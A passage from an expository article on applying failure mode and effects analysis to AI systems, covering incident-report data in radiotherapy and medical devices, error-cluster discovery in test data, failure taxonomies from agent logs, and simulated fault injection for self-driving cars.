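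The results in Erlangen fit this pattern. After ten months, the test raised one rating, for missing or wrongly labelled outlines of organs that the beam should spare, from the experts' 3 (several times a year) to a 4 (once a month). This increased the failure's RPN by a third, and the hospital revised its procedures and templates and trained its staff. Staff reported the failure 68 times in all, or more than four times a month, so even a 4 looks low, but the method raises a rating only one step at a time. In 54 of the 68 cases, the organ was in a region that received little radiation.

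The test could not disprove the other 22 original ratings, but this is weak support for them because the other ten failure modes that staff reported had only 23 reports in total. The counts were also imprecise because two people sometimes reported the same incident, staff sometimes noted that a failure had happened several times before, and some reports fitted more than one failure mode.

Measuring time in days also causes a problem when the number of patients changes. If a hospital starts treating twice as many patients, it will receive about twice as many reports, and the test may raise a rating even though the risk to each patient has not changed. Counting treatments instead of days would avoid this. The Erlangen team had the figures to do so, with 34 reports on treatment delivery over 58,313 treatment sessions and 17 on imaging over 3,388 scans. For the lidar detector, a fleet operator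 could count the vehicles its cars meet in spray. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* adds that the number of incidents does not always reflect outcomes, a problem that can be worse when several sites share a system.

### Why the hospital never lowered a rating

The method can raise an occurrence rating but never lower it, because a lack of reports has more than one explanation. Of the 12 failure modes that nobody reported, eight were rated as occurring once a year or less, so 15 months without a report would not be surprising. Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether the other four went unreported because the hospital's precautions were working or because staff saw the failures and did not report them.

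Researchers at one cancer centre suspected that incidents were under-reported. Their staff reported about 0.6 incidents per 1,000 treatment sessions, while a study of two other cancer centres found 1.3 errors per 1,000 attendances. The researchers concluded that their figure was too low and treated every expert rating as a minimum. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a study of 14 years of US reports, also treated its counts as lower bounds.

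Under-reporting also weakens the sequential test. If staff report half of all failures, a failure with a true rate of 0.02 a day produces only 0.01 reports a day. In the example above, the test would be about 90% likely to accept the experts' rating, even though that rating is too low. A team that has removed duplicate reports can put some trust in an increase, but it can conclude very little from the absence of one.

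According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, people fail to report adverse events because they do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is not customary. The first reason probably matters a lot for AI, because a physician who corrects a model's outline may see the correction as ordinary work rather than a response to a failure.

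Kornek and colleagues suggest counting successes automatically. The hospital's database records how often staff finish the outlines on time, whereas a late set is recorded only if somebody writes a report. With complete counts of successes and failures, a team could lower a rating as well as raise it. For an outlining model, the software could log every outline and every correction. The log would still miss errors that the physician did not notice, which are the ones most likely to reach the patient.

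### From text to worksheet rows

A physicist can read 304 reports, but large manufacturers and regulators collect many thousands. Several groups have tried to automate the work but have tested quite different things.

One approach is to extract pairs of components and failures. Companies usually compile these pairs by hand from parts lists and failure reports. Xu, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *A data-driven approach for constructing the component-failure mode matrix for FMEA*, automated this for short descriptions of quality problems. They used one algorithm to find frequent failure terms, a dictionary to merge synonyms, and a second algorithm to match the terms with a list of components. The result is a matrix showing which parts fail in which ways.

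The method found more combinations in records about car seats than a standard technique for mining frequent patterns did. The extra combinations are helpful only if they are correct, and a team would have to check them. Because the method starts from frequent terms, it could also miss a rare and dangerous failure, which may appear in only one or two records.

Another approach is to train models to predict the ratings. Sader, Husti and Daróczi (2020), in *Enhancing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Using Auto Machine Learning*, used a year's records of 1,532 failures from a Hungarian factory that makes parts for combine harvesters. Each record had a description of the failure and ratings that experts had reviewed. They trained models on most of the records and tested them on the remaining 10%, about 150 failures. Average precision, the share of the models' answers that matched the experts',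 was between 87% and 93%. Average recall, the share of the experts' answers that the models recovered, was between 68% and 88%.

These figures measure agreement with the factory's own experts. The models could save the quality team time and make its ratings more consistent, but they would also repeat the team's mistakes. Predicting occurrence seems particularly odd, since the factory defines it as the number of times a problem has arisen in a given period and could just count them.

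Language models can also suggest causes. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models including Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed the root causes of radiotherapy incidents and matched human experts with over 90% accuracy. In a later study, a model sorted 254 incident descriptions into standard categories for risk assessment. Such a tool could save a clinic many hours. But if the reporter left out the cause, as about half of those in Erlangen did, both the model and the expert whose answer serves as the standard have to infer it.

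Matching a new report with a known failure is a simpler task. Kornek and colleagues found that when the screen showed too many buttons, busy staff skipped the list of known failures and opened a new issue. They suggest that a language model could narrow the list first. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a similar tool for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. The tool searches for earlier incidents that resemble a new report, so that editors can link them.

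The most ambitious approach is to generate scenarios that have not happened yet. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (August 2026) presented HaGen, a tool that uses a NASA collection of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. They sampled 9,964 reports and set aside 1,993 of them for testing.

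The user chooses an outcome, such as a diverted flight. A language model fills in a form with contributing factors, such as the weather, the phase of flight and the component involved, and describes how they combined. Ordinary FMEA handles such combinations poorly.

Mascia and colleagues tested three small open language models. In their preferred setup, the model was given three past reports with the same outcome, and 13% of its scenarios were invalid because of a formatting error, a wrong outcome or a value that was not on the list. A hybrid version, in which a search algorithm chooses the factors and the language model writes only the account, produced no invalid scenarios. The algorithm favours combinations with precedents in past reports, but a precedent counts the same whether it occurred once or a hundred times, so the resulting score cannot serve as an occurrence rating.

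Mascia and colleagues judged realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar report in the test set. In the preferred setup, a scenario and its closest report shared on average 46% of their combined factors, which was no better than older methods that used no language model. No experts rated the scenarios. The measure also gives higher scores to scenarios that resemble past events, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge, although an analyst would most like to see plausible scenarios unlike past events. They define a novel scenario as a new combination of known factors, so the tool is unlikely to find an entirely new kind of failure.

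HaGen links each scenario to the most similar reports in the test set, so an analyst can compare them. The model was not given those reports, so a link shows that something similar has happened but not where the scenario came from. The collection is also biased towards hazards that somebody noticed and survived.

### Adverse-event reports on AI medical devices

The largest body of field records on AI products concerns medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps MAUDE, a public database of adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Clinicians and patients may also submit reports.

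Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, concerning only 36 devices. Some of the difference comes from the years covered, and some probably from how each group identified AI devices and matched them to reports. The database makes both tasks difficult, and Wang, Lyell and colleagues built text classifiers to find the rare reports that involve machine learning.

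Most of the 943 reports concern a few products. A system that identifies microbes in patient samples accounts for 319, and a home blood glucose monitor accounts for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own counts the four largest product types account for only 82%. They warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

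Even a few reports can help identify failure modes. A remote heart-rate monitoring platform had only two, and both described emergency alerts that did not reach the intended staff. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but any FMEA of such a platform should include this failure mode. Many reports on the microbe identification system describe misidentifications that seem to result from gaps in its reference profiles, so the team also learns a likely cause.

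Reports of this kind are much less useful for the ratings. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% lacked a date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The recorded severity can also mislead. In both reports classed as deaths, the callers did not blame the device. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, but it investigated and attributed the miss to an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

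The difference between faulty devices and faulty use matters for FMEA. In a study of 266 reports, described in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, David Lyell and colleagues found that problems with how people used the devices, and what they used them for, were more likely to harm patients than errors in the algorithms. In one example the university gives, people having a heart attack relied on a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm, and some put off seeking help. The monitor could not detect heart attacks and was not designed to.

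Some failures of AI devices never appear in reports about individual patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, though only 30 have it. The device is miscalibrated, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for patients who turn out to be healthy. A gradual loss of accuracy as the patient population changes is equally hard to report. European rules partly cover such cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that screens prostate scans, advises hospitals to report a cluster of missed cancers as a suspected serious incident, and to report a drop in performance at one site or for one group of patients.

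Recalls give a rough idea of how much incident reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no records in either for 22 of the 43. Manufacturers may have discovered some of these problems before they caused a reportable incident, and searching by product name will have missed some records. Even so, a team relying on these databases would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

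Among recalled devices with reports, the most common problems were use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). For nine recalled devices, some reports had too little information to identify the problem. These categories are much too broad for a worksheet, so a team would have to read the descriptions to find the conditions behind each failure.

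The most basic information missing from the reports is how many times people used each device. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) had no procedure counts for its 8,617 reports on catheters for removing blood clots, which are not AI products, so it could not estimate the probability of any complication, only rank complications by how often people reported them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, conclude that reports on AI in healthcare also show that harm occurs, but not how often. They add that reports rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

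Reviewers can measure failure rates by examining a known number of cases instead of waiting for reports. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. An FMEA team could use the 7.8% to rate occurrence and the 58% to rate detection. Because more than half of the harmful recommendations got past the clinician, detection would get the worst rating, 10, on the scale used for the Radiation Planning Assistant.

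Severity is harder to determine. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model. The recommendations in the notes that reviewers labeled harmful may therefore cause harm less often than the label suggests. However, the trial measured the model's overall effect, and the model's good advice may have offset some of the harm from its bad advice.

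### Public databases of AI incidents

Outside medicine, most public records of AI failures come from the news. The AI Incident Database held 874 incidents in January 2025, when *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorted them by the types of failure that developers had described in interviews. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions an earlier classification built from 283 public incidents. A team starting an FMEA could use such a classification as a checklist. It would be a poor guide to how often each failure occurs, because journalists choose interesting stories and nobody knows how many uses went well.

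The databases also tend to record the harm in more detail than the failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared several of them and found no explicit field for the failure mechanism of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The registry requires such a field. This makes its entries more like FMEA rows, because a team can look for the same mechanism in its own system even if the original harm occurred in a different industry. The records can also serve as starting points for test scenarios.

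An outsider can fill in that field only if the mechanism is public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers and operators can collect much fuller data on their own systems. Their logs can also show how often the system ran without trouble, the figure missing from MAUDE. A developer with good logs can therefore estimate occurrence far better than a regulator or a competitor can, but others can check the rating only if the developer shares the data.

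## The case for learning failure modes from test data

Developers have good logs of a trained model before anyone uses the product. Engineers can look up the scene for every vehicle that a lidar detector misses in a test recording. Unlike most incident reports, the recordings also include the vehicles the detector found.

Engineers who favour learning failure modes from test data expect a model's errors to cluster. For example, a detector trained on few examples of trucks carrying cars will probably miss such loads repeatedly. Engineers can then find the pattern by searching the misses, even if nobody in the FMEA meeting thought of it.

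### Scenes that the experts' diagram cannot explain

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) works this out in detail for a lidar detector at the car-parts supplier Bosch. A related doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), gives the motive, which is that roads contain triggering conditions that experts may overlook, and new ones appear after a team has finished its analysis.

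The Bosch team mounted four lidars on the roof of a car and recorded mostly on European highways. Two experts then drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In their diagram, the detector may miss a vehicle because the vehicle is partly hidden (occlusion) or partly outside the sensor's view (truncation), or because of reflections. Weather affects detection through the state of the road and the light.

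The team filled in the tables by counting, using a random 80% of the data:

probability of an outcome under given conditions = (records with those conditions and that outcome) ÷ (records with those conditions)

Each record in the remaining 20% then receives the probability that the table assigns to what actually happened. A p-value shows how unusual that probability is compared with the training records. Because many records share the same probability, the p-value is a range:

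from L ÷ (M + 1) to (L + E + 1) ÷ (M + 1)

Here M is the number of training records, L is the number with a lower probability, and E is the number with the same probability. Each record's score is the share of its range that lies below 0.05. The method flags a scene when the average score of its records is more than 0.05.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector missed 40 of 2,000 fully visible vehicles in training, a probability of 0.02, and now misses another. If 150 of 9,999 training records have a lower probability and only those 40 have the same probability, the range runs from 0.015 to 0.0191, and the miss scores 1. In a scene with ten vehicles the threshold is 0.5, so this single miss is enough to flag the scene. A scene with 30 vehicles would need two such misses. A badly hidden vehicle that the detector finds can also score 1, because the test covers unlikely detections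 as well as unlikely misses.

On average the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect. The threshold does not allow for random variation, so the method will flag some scenes by chance. In the random split that produced the most flagged scenes, the experts examined 62 for missed detections. They saw nothing new in 29 and proposed at least one new condition in each of the other 33. The table lists their proposals, which add up to more than 33 because a scene could have several.

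| Proposed condition | Scenes | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 20 | Accepted |
| Vehicle dimensions | 20 | Not retested |
| Lane discretisation (division of the road into lanes) | 13 | Not retested |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) | 11 | Rejected |
| Error in the ground-truth labels | 8 | No labels to test it with |
| Driving context (highway or urban) | 7 | Undecided |
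| Cars loaded on a trailer | 5 | No labels to test it with |
| Another lane at a different height | 3 | No labels to test it with |
| Construction | 2 | No labels to test it with |
| Divider on the road | 1 | Not retested |

To retest a condition, the team added it to the diagram as a cause, recalculated the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density as a cause of missed detections cut the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, and adding it as a cause of occlusion cut the number flagged for occlusion by about 50%. The experts accepted both links. They rejected vehicle activity because adding it increased the number of flagged scenes by 29%.

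Driving context reduced the number by only 4%, and the experts left it undecided because the data contained 863 urban points and 199,645 highway points. The paper describes the dataset as "around twenty thousand instances", but these two counts alone add up to 200,508, so the figure may be an error for two hundred thousand.

The main success was identifying traffic density, which the paper's introduction already describes as a known influence on lidar, citing the team's earlier work. The test therefore recovered a known factor that the experts had left out of their diagram. Cars on a trailer are a better example of a condition that experts might miss in a meeting, but without labels the team could not retest it. Label errors are not a triggering condition, but finding them is useful because a labeled vehicle that was never there would otherwise count as a missed detection and inflate the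 occurrence rating.

A better fit also doesn't prove a cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third variable might explain the link between traffic density and missed detections. The method is best at finding rare conditions, because an unlisted condition that causes misses often enough raises the probabilities in the tables, and those misses stop looking unusual. Construction and road dividers together appeared in only three scenes, which suggests that other conditions remain unseen.

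### Finding clusters automatically

Two experts can inspect 62 scenes, but a large test set may contain many thousands of errors. Slice discovery is a family of methods that searches for the patterns automatically. A slice is a group of cases that share a property a person can name, and it counts as an error slice if

average error in the group − average error overall > a chosen threshold

One approach is to cluster the errors. *VISLIX* (2025) crops each wrong detection and its surroundings out of the image, converts the crop into a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for dense groups. For a car detector, it found one group of errors at an airport and another involving motorcycles. The method treats isolated errors as noise, which makes sense for finding patterns but is risky for an FMEA, where a single miss of an unusual vehicle may deserve its own row.

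Another approach, used in *HiBug2* (2025), is to tag every object with attributes such as colour and pose, then search for combinations with high error rates. But a tag such as "occluded" loses detail because it doesn't show what is hiding the object.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, starts from written hypotheses instead. A language model lists conditions that should make the task hard, and automatic descriptions of the test images provide further hypotheses. A second model scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, and the method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more likely as the fit improves. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and "cars severely occluded by trees" had too few examples to decide.

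### How many of the clusters are real

Nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses to check the clusters against. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that different people describe the same group of images very differently. Researchers therefore take datasets with known weaknesses and test whether a method recovers those weaknesses.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on four image datasets, each with two known weaknesses. In one dataset, a model that sorts birds into land birds and water birds relies too much on the background, so it tends to fail on land birds over water and water birds over land. For each weakness, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical images were examples of that weakness. Their own method scored between 78% and 100%, an older one called Domino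 scored between 41% and 86%, and a third, Spotlight, never exceeded 25%.

The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Domino scored at most 72% on the bird images in this comparison, while Zhang and colleagues report 100% for the same method and dataset. Konforti's team drew its validation images from the training set, where the misleading link between bird and background persists. This may explain some of the gap.

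These scores show whether a method finds a weakness researchers already know about, but not how many of its other clusters are real. Konforti and colleagues judged those by eye and acknowledge that some reflect noise. One convincing cluster came from a model that adds two handwritten digits; the model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to an answer by comparing two methods with human experts. Three senior researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 error slices, and annotators marked which objects belonged to each. The study used a language model to judge which of the methods' proposals matched these slices. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices. About 74% matched one of the researchers' slices, and together they covered 90% of the researchers' list. *HiBug2*'s method proposed 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, and they covered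 71% of the list. A safety team could review 102 proposals in a few days, but could hardly review 3,666.

The benchmark does not show that the other 26% were false alarms. To make it clean, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with the correct answers wherever an error fell outside the 21 slices. This also removed the errors from any real weakness the researchers had overlooked. The 74% therefore measures agreement with experts, and the benchmark cannot test whether test data reveals conditions no expert listed, which is the main claim made for using such data.

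On the benchmark's ten-image measure, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% alone, those drawn from the images 21%, and the two together 73%. Most of the useful hypotheses therefore came from general knowledge, and the test data served mainly to check them. People wrote the benchmark, so it probably favours hypotheses that people would think of, and the images may be more useful than these scores suggest.

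### Turning a cluster into a worksheet row

Suppose a search of the lidar detector's misses finds a cluster of motorcycles beside crash barriers. An engineer would enter "misses a motorcycle" as the failure mode and "close to a crash barrier" as the triggering condition. To rate occurrence, the engineer needs every motorcycle near a barrier in the test set, including the ones the detector found, and an estimate of how often cars encounter such motorcycles on the road. The engineer has to get the severity rating from another source.

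Before adding the row, the engineer should check the cluster on recordings that the search did not use. Of 3,666 unrelated groups tested at the usual 5% significance level, about 180 would pass by chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) separates the two steps in a benchmark of 886 settings, searching one dataset and scoring the result on another.

Clusters can also overlap. In an experiment with *HiBug2*, retraining a model on one error slice also improved its accuracy on others that shared a tag, such as white objects. An FMEA team that gave each slice its own row and added up the occurrences would count some errors twice. It might also develop several remedies when one would be enough.

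A cluster's name may not identify the cause of its failures either. In the bird dataset, the model correctly classified about 80% of the images that fit the obvious label for one weakness, "land birds over water". Konforti and colleagues traced one group of failures to the birds' size. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were water birds, and no medium-sized bird beside a lake was a land bird. A developer adding pictures of land birds over water would do better to choose medium-sized ones.

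Some evidence suggests that such detail about failures leads to better fixes. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They retrained a detector with extra weight on such images, and its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Retraining with equal weight on all bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

A developer can also keep the system out of the conditions where it fails. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used a set of driving images to learn ten clusters of conditions, based on weather, scene, time of day and image quality. They linked two of the clusters to unreliable object detection, including one for a dark city street on a clear night. They excluded both clusters from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the validation images inside it.

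The clusters were too coarse to make the remaining images safe. In about 40% of them, the detector missed an object and the monitor that Salvi and colleagues had trained to predict such failures raised no alarm. Misses that would have led to a collision with a stopped car ahead were much rarer, at about 0.5% of images, but the monitor caught none of them. Weather and brightness probably don't predict well enough which object the detector will miss.

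All these methods depend on identifying the model's errors, which usually requires expensive labelling. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to look for missed vehicles in unlabelled video. If the detector reports a car in one frame, tracking software can predict where it should be in the next, and a gap suggests a miss. Two cameras side by side allow a similar check. A classifier then separates real misses from tracking errors. With the best detector, it reached an average precision of 0.94 on real driving video. But the most dangerous misses, in which the detector fails to find a car in every frame and from both cameras, never produce an inconsistency.

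### Rows for data the developer does not have

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) addresses conditions missing from test recordings by sorting the inputs a model could receive before evaluating the model on them. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, from companies including Thales and Airbus, wrote the method for a planned aviation standard.

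The team sorts inputs by whether they lie inside the model's design domain and whether the training sample included them. One example is a model used during takeoff. The specification covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet, and speeds up to Mach 0.4. The developers had too few takeoffs below sea level for training, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and the software around it has to handle the rest. For each group of inputs, the team writes down possible effects and mitigations, much as it would in an FMEA. The table shows a selection of these.

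| Input | Example | Possible effect | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the training sample | A familiar takeoff | Poor output on particular known inputs | Detect those inputs and replace or filter them |
| Ordinary, outside the sample | An unfamiliar speed and altitude within the limits | Poor output in some regions of the domain | Detect weak regions, monitor for drift, switch to another function |
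| Outside the model's domain | A takeoff below sea level | Model malfunctions | Block the input and switch to another function |
| Inside the domain only through a data error | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 | Wrong output for the true altitude | Cross-check against an independent input |
| Inside the domain, but unusual in a way nobody recorded | Air warmer than in the training data | Wrong output that looks normal | Search for missing parameters during development; limit the output range |

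The last row is the hardest to handle. Speed and altitude look ordinary, so a monitor that checks only those two can't detect the warm air. The equivalent for the lidar detector would be spray in a dataset that records rainfall but not standing water. To fix this, somebody has to realise that temperature or standing water matters, which takes expertise or an unexplained error of the kind Adee's method flags.

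The approach gives a team a systematic set of questions but no failure rates. Kaakai and colleagues say that their tables are incomplete examples and that validation rests largely on agreement within the standards committee, while companies try the method on applications such as collision avoidance. A specification can also be wrong. In their example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, and if the requirements had overlooked this, the developers would discover the omission only once the model was in service.

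### Failure taxonomies from the logs of AI agents

Nobody can list the possible inputs to an AI agent that writes software or searches the web as neatly as they can list speed and altitude. But an agent leaves a log, or trace, of each message, tool call and result, and researchers have read these logs to build lists of failure modes.

Much of this work starts from MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. They derived the categories from logs of more than 200 tasks from seven multi-agent systems. Six expert annotators took part, and agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 after several rounds of comparing labels and refining definitions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 41.8% for problems with the specification, 36.9% for misalignment between agents,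 and 21.3% for poor checking of the result.

Agreement is lower when the list is longer. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) defined 65 types of failure from 397 records in research papers and 1,196 in public GitHub projects. Kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4 in a first trial of the labelling. After they clarified the definitions, two people labelling the type of failure independently reached 0.65 on 150 GitHub cases and 0.72 on 80 cases from the literature. These later scores are respectable, but an occurrence rating for one of the 65 types would still depend noticeably on who did the labelling.

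Automating failure analysis does not make it consistent. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same agent outputs and definitions, and their answers differed on the detailed cause of failure.

Li and colleagues checked 50 of their cases individually and judged that 39 did not fit any of MAST's 14 modes. Many involved tools, external services or the computing environment, which MAST was not designed to cover. The remedy depends on whether the agent or its environment caused the failure. If an agent keeps repeating a failed request because it ignores the error message, developers should limit retries. If the request fails because an external service has changed its interface, they need to monitor the service.

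Failure modes also differ between systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep private information, and found failure modes with no equivalent in MAST. Three of MAST's modes, including loss of the conversation history, did not arise among these agents.

Failure frequencies transfer between systems even less well than failure categories. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed tasks from three systems. Incorrect code accounted for 48% of failures in AutoGen-Code and 46% in SWE-Agent, but for none in RCLAgent, where 53% came from missing a critical trace. These percentages are rough, since they would fit samples as small as 29, 39 and 19 failures, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. A team that copied its occurrence ratings from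 a published taxonomy could easily be wrong about its own system's most common failure.

A developer can build a list from its own logs instead. The method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates this and adapts the list to the system's design. It produced 13 role-specific failure modes for a system whose agents had distinct roles, and none for a simpler system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends starting from local logs, and its author had once used a list that omitted the failures that dominated the project. The book acknowledges that no controlled result shows the procedure improves an agent system, and that no measurement supports the common advice to read at least 100 logs.

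*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers some guidance on how many failed runs to collect. Its taxonomy has 26 detailed failure types drawn from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of the types on average, samples of 500 about 95%, and samples of 2,000 about 99%. The last types to appear included misreading a tool's output, which could be serious in an agent that acts on what it reads. These percentages cover only the types found in the full set, not failures that none of the 3,211 runs contained.

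A behaviour common in failed runs does not necessarily cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well and found that agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of both kinds (71% and 59%). Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. A team that read only the failed runs would have put "repeats a step" near the top of its worksheet and might have wasted effort suppressing a harmless behaviour.

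## The case for simulating failures and measuring their effects

A team can deliberately produce a behaviour seen in the logs, such as an agent repeating a step, to test whether it causes failures. Doing this with a car on a public road would be reckless, because hiding a stopped vehicle from the car's detector could cause a crash. In simulation, the same trial takes a few minutes of computing, and engineers can repeat it thousands of times at different speeds and distances.

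Engineers who favour simulation want to fill in the effects column of the FMEA worksheet by experiment instead of by reasoning through the design. Their case is strongest for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, compared the two approaches on the motor controller of an electric bicycle, which contains no machine learning. They asked the engineer who designed it what each of 13 faults would do, then simulated the faults. The simulation differed from the engineer's expectations for five of them. For example, the engineer expected that the motor would keep accelerating if the speed regulator's output stuck at a constant value. In the simulation, the bicycle reached about 40 km/h, above the legal limit of 25 km/h, and then slowed sharply without any command from the rider whenever the fault cleared.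 The engineer's entry would have left out this sudden slowing, which could throw a rider off balance.

One of the five surprises came from a bug in the simulation model. Noise on a sensor produced a value that the inverter model could not accept, so the run stopped with an error. The error exposed an input that nobody had planned for, but it did not show how a real bicycle would respond. People also designed the faults, and Bombarda and colleagues estimate that learning enough about the system to do so took six months.

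### Choosing which faults to inject

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a signal or component to see how the system responds. In a self-driving car, engineers might flip a bit in the processor or delete a vehicle from the software's list of objects. Most such faults have no effect because new sensor data arrive several times a second and replace the corrupted values, which makes it difficult to find the few faults that matter.

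An influential early solution was DriveFI, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) presented in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. It measures safety at each moment as a distance:

safety margin = free distance − stopping distance

The free distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance is how far it would travel while braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe as long as the margin, which is the free distance minus the stopping distance, is positive both along the road and sideways. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

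In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. With a margin of 20 metres, the car would probably have had time to recover.

DriveFI looks for such moments with a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Adee's team drew for its lidar detector. Here the arrows follow the data through the driving software, from the perceived objects to the commands and the car's motion, over three successive time steps. Jha and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults. DriveFI then goes through a fault-free drive moment by moment:

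1. It sets one variable, such as the throttle command, to a corrupted value and removes the arrows leading into it, because its usual causes no longer determine it.
2. It uses the network to predict the car's most likely speed and heading at the next step.
3. It calculates the new stopping distance from the equations of motion, and keeps the fault if the margin has gone.

Jha and colleagues tested this on three simulated city drives with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Each drive had 2,400 scenes (one camera frame each), and 41 types of fault were possible in each scene, giving 98,400 candidates per drive. Simulating all of one drive's candidates would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked 561 faults across the three drives in less than four hours, and simulating those took about 54 more hours. In 460 of the simulations (82%), the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left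 its lane. All 460 hazards arose in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

By comparison, 5,000 random injections produced no hazards. This comparison somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage, though the advantage is still very large. If at least 460 of the 295,200 candidates were hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about eight. The random injections were probably milder on average, since many of them flipped bits in a processor running different driving software, from NVIDIA.

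For an FMEA, the 68 scenes are probably more useful than the list of faults. Many of them occurred just as the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. A team could therefore make the vague row "loses an obstacle" more specific by adding when the loss is dangerous. In one of the three drives, no other vehicle was in the car's path, and DriveFI found no critical faults.

DriveFI's faults lasted for a single frame, as a brief electronic error might. A detector that works poorly in spray can miss the same vehicle for many frames in a row, which leaves the software less chance to recover. In the DriveFI study, holding the throttle at its maximum for 30 frames caused a hazard without carefully chosen timing.

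*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write fault tests, which takes ten minutes for each type of fault, compared with an estimated 12 hours by hand. With the time saved, a team could test many more of the rows in its FMEA.

### Six kinds of false perception at one junction

In November 2026, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues published *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, which presents a method for testing the effects of perception errors without knowing their causes. They corrupt the information passing from the perception software to the control software, and call the resulting false perceptions hallucinations.

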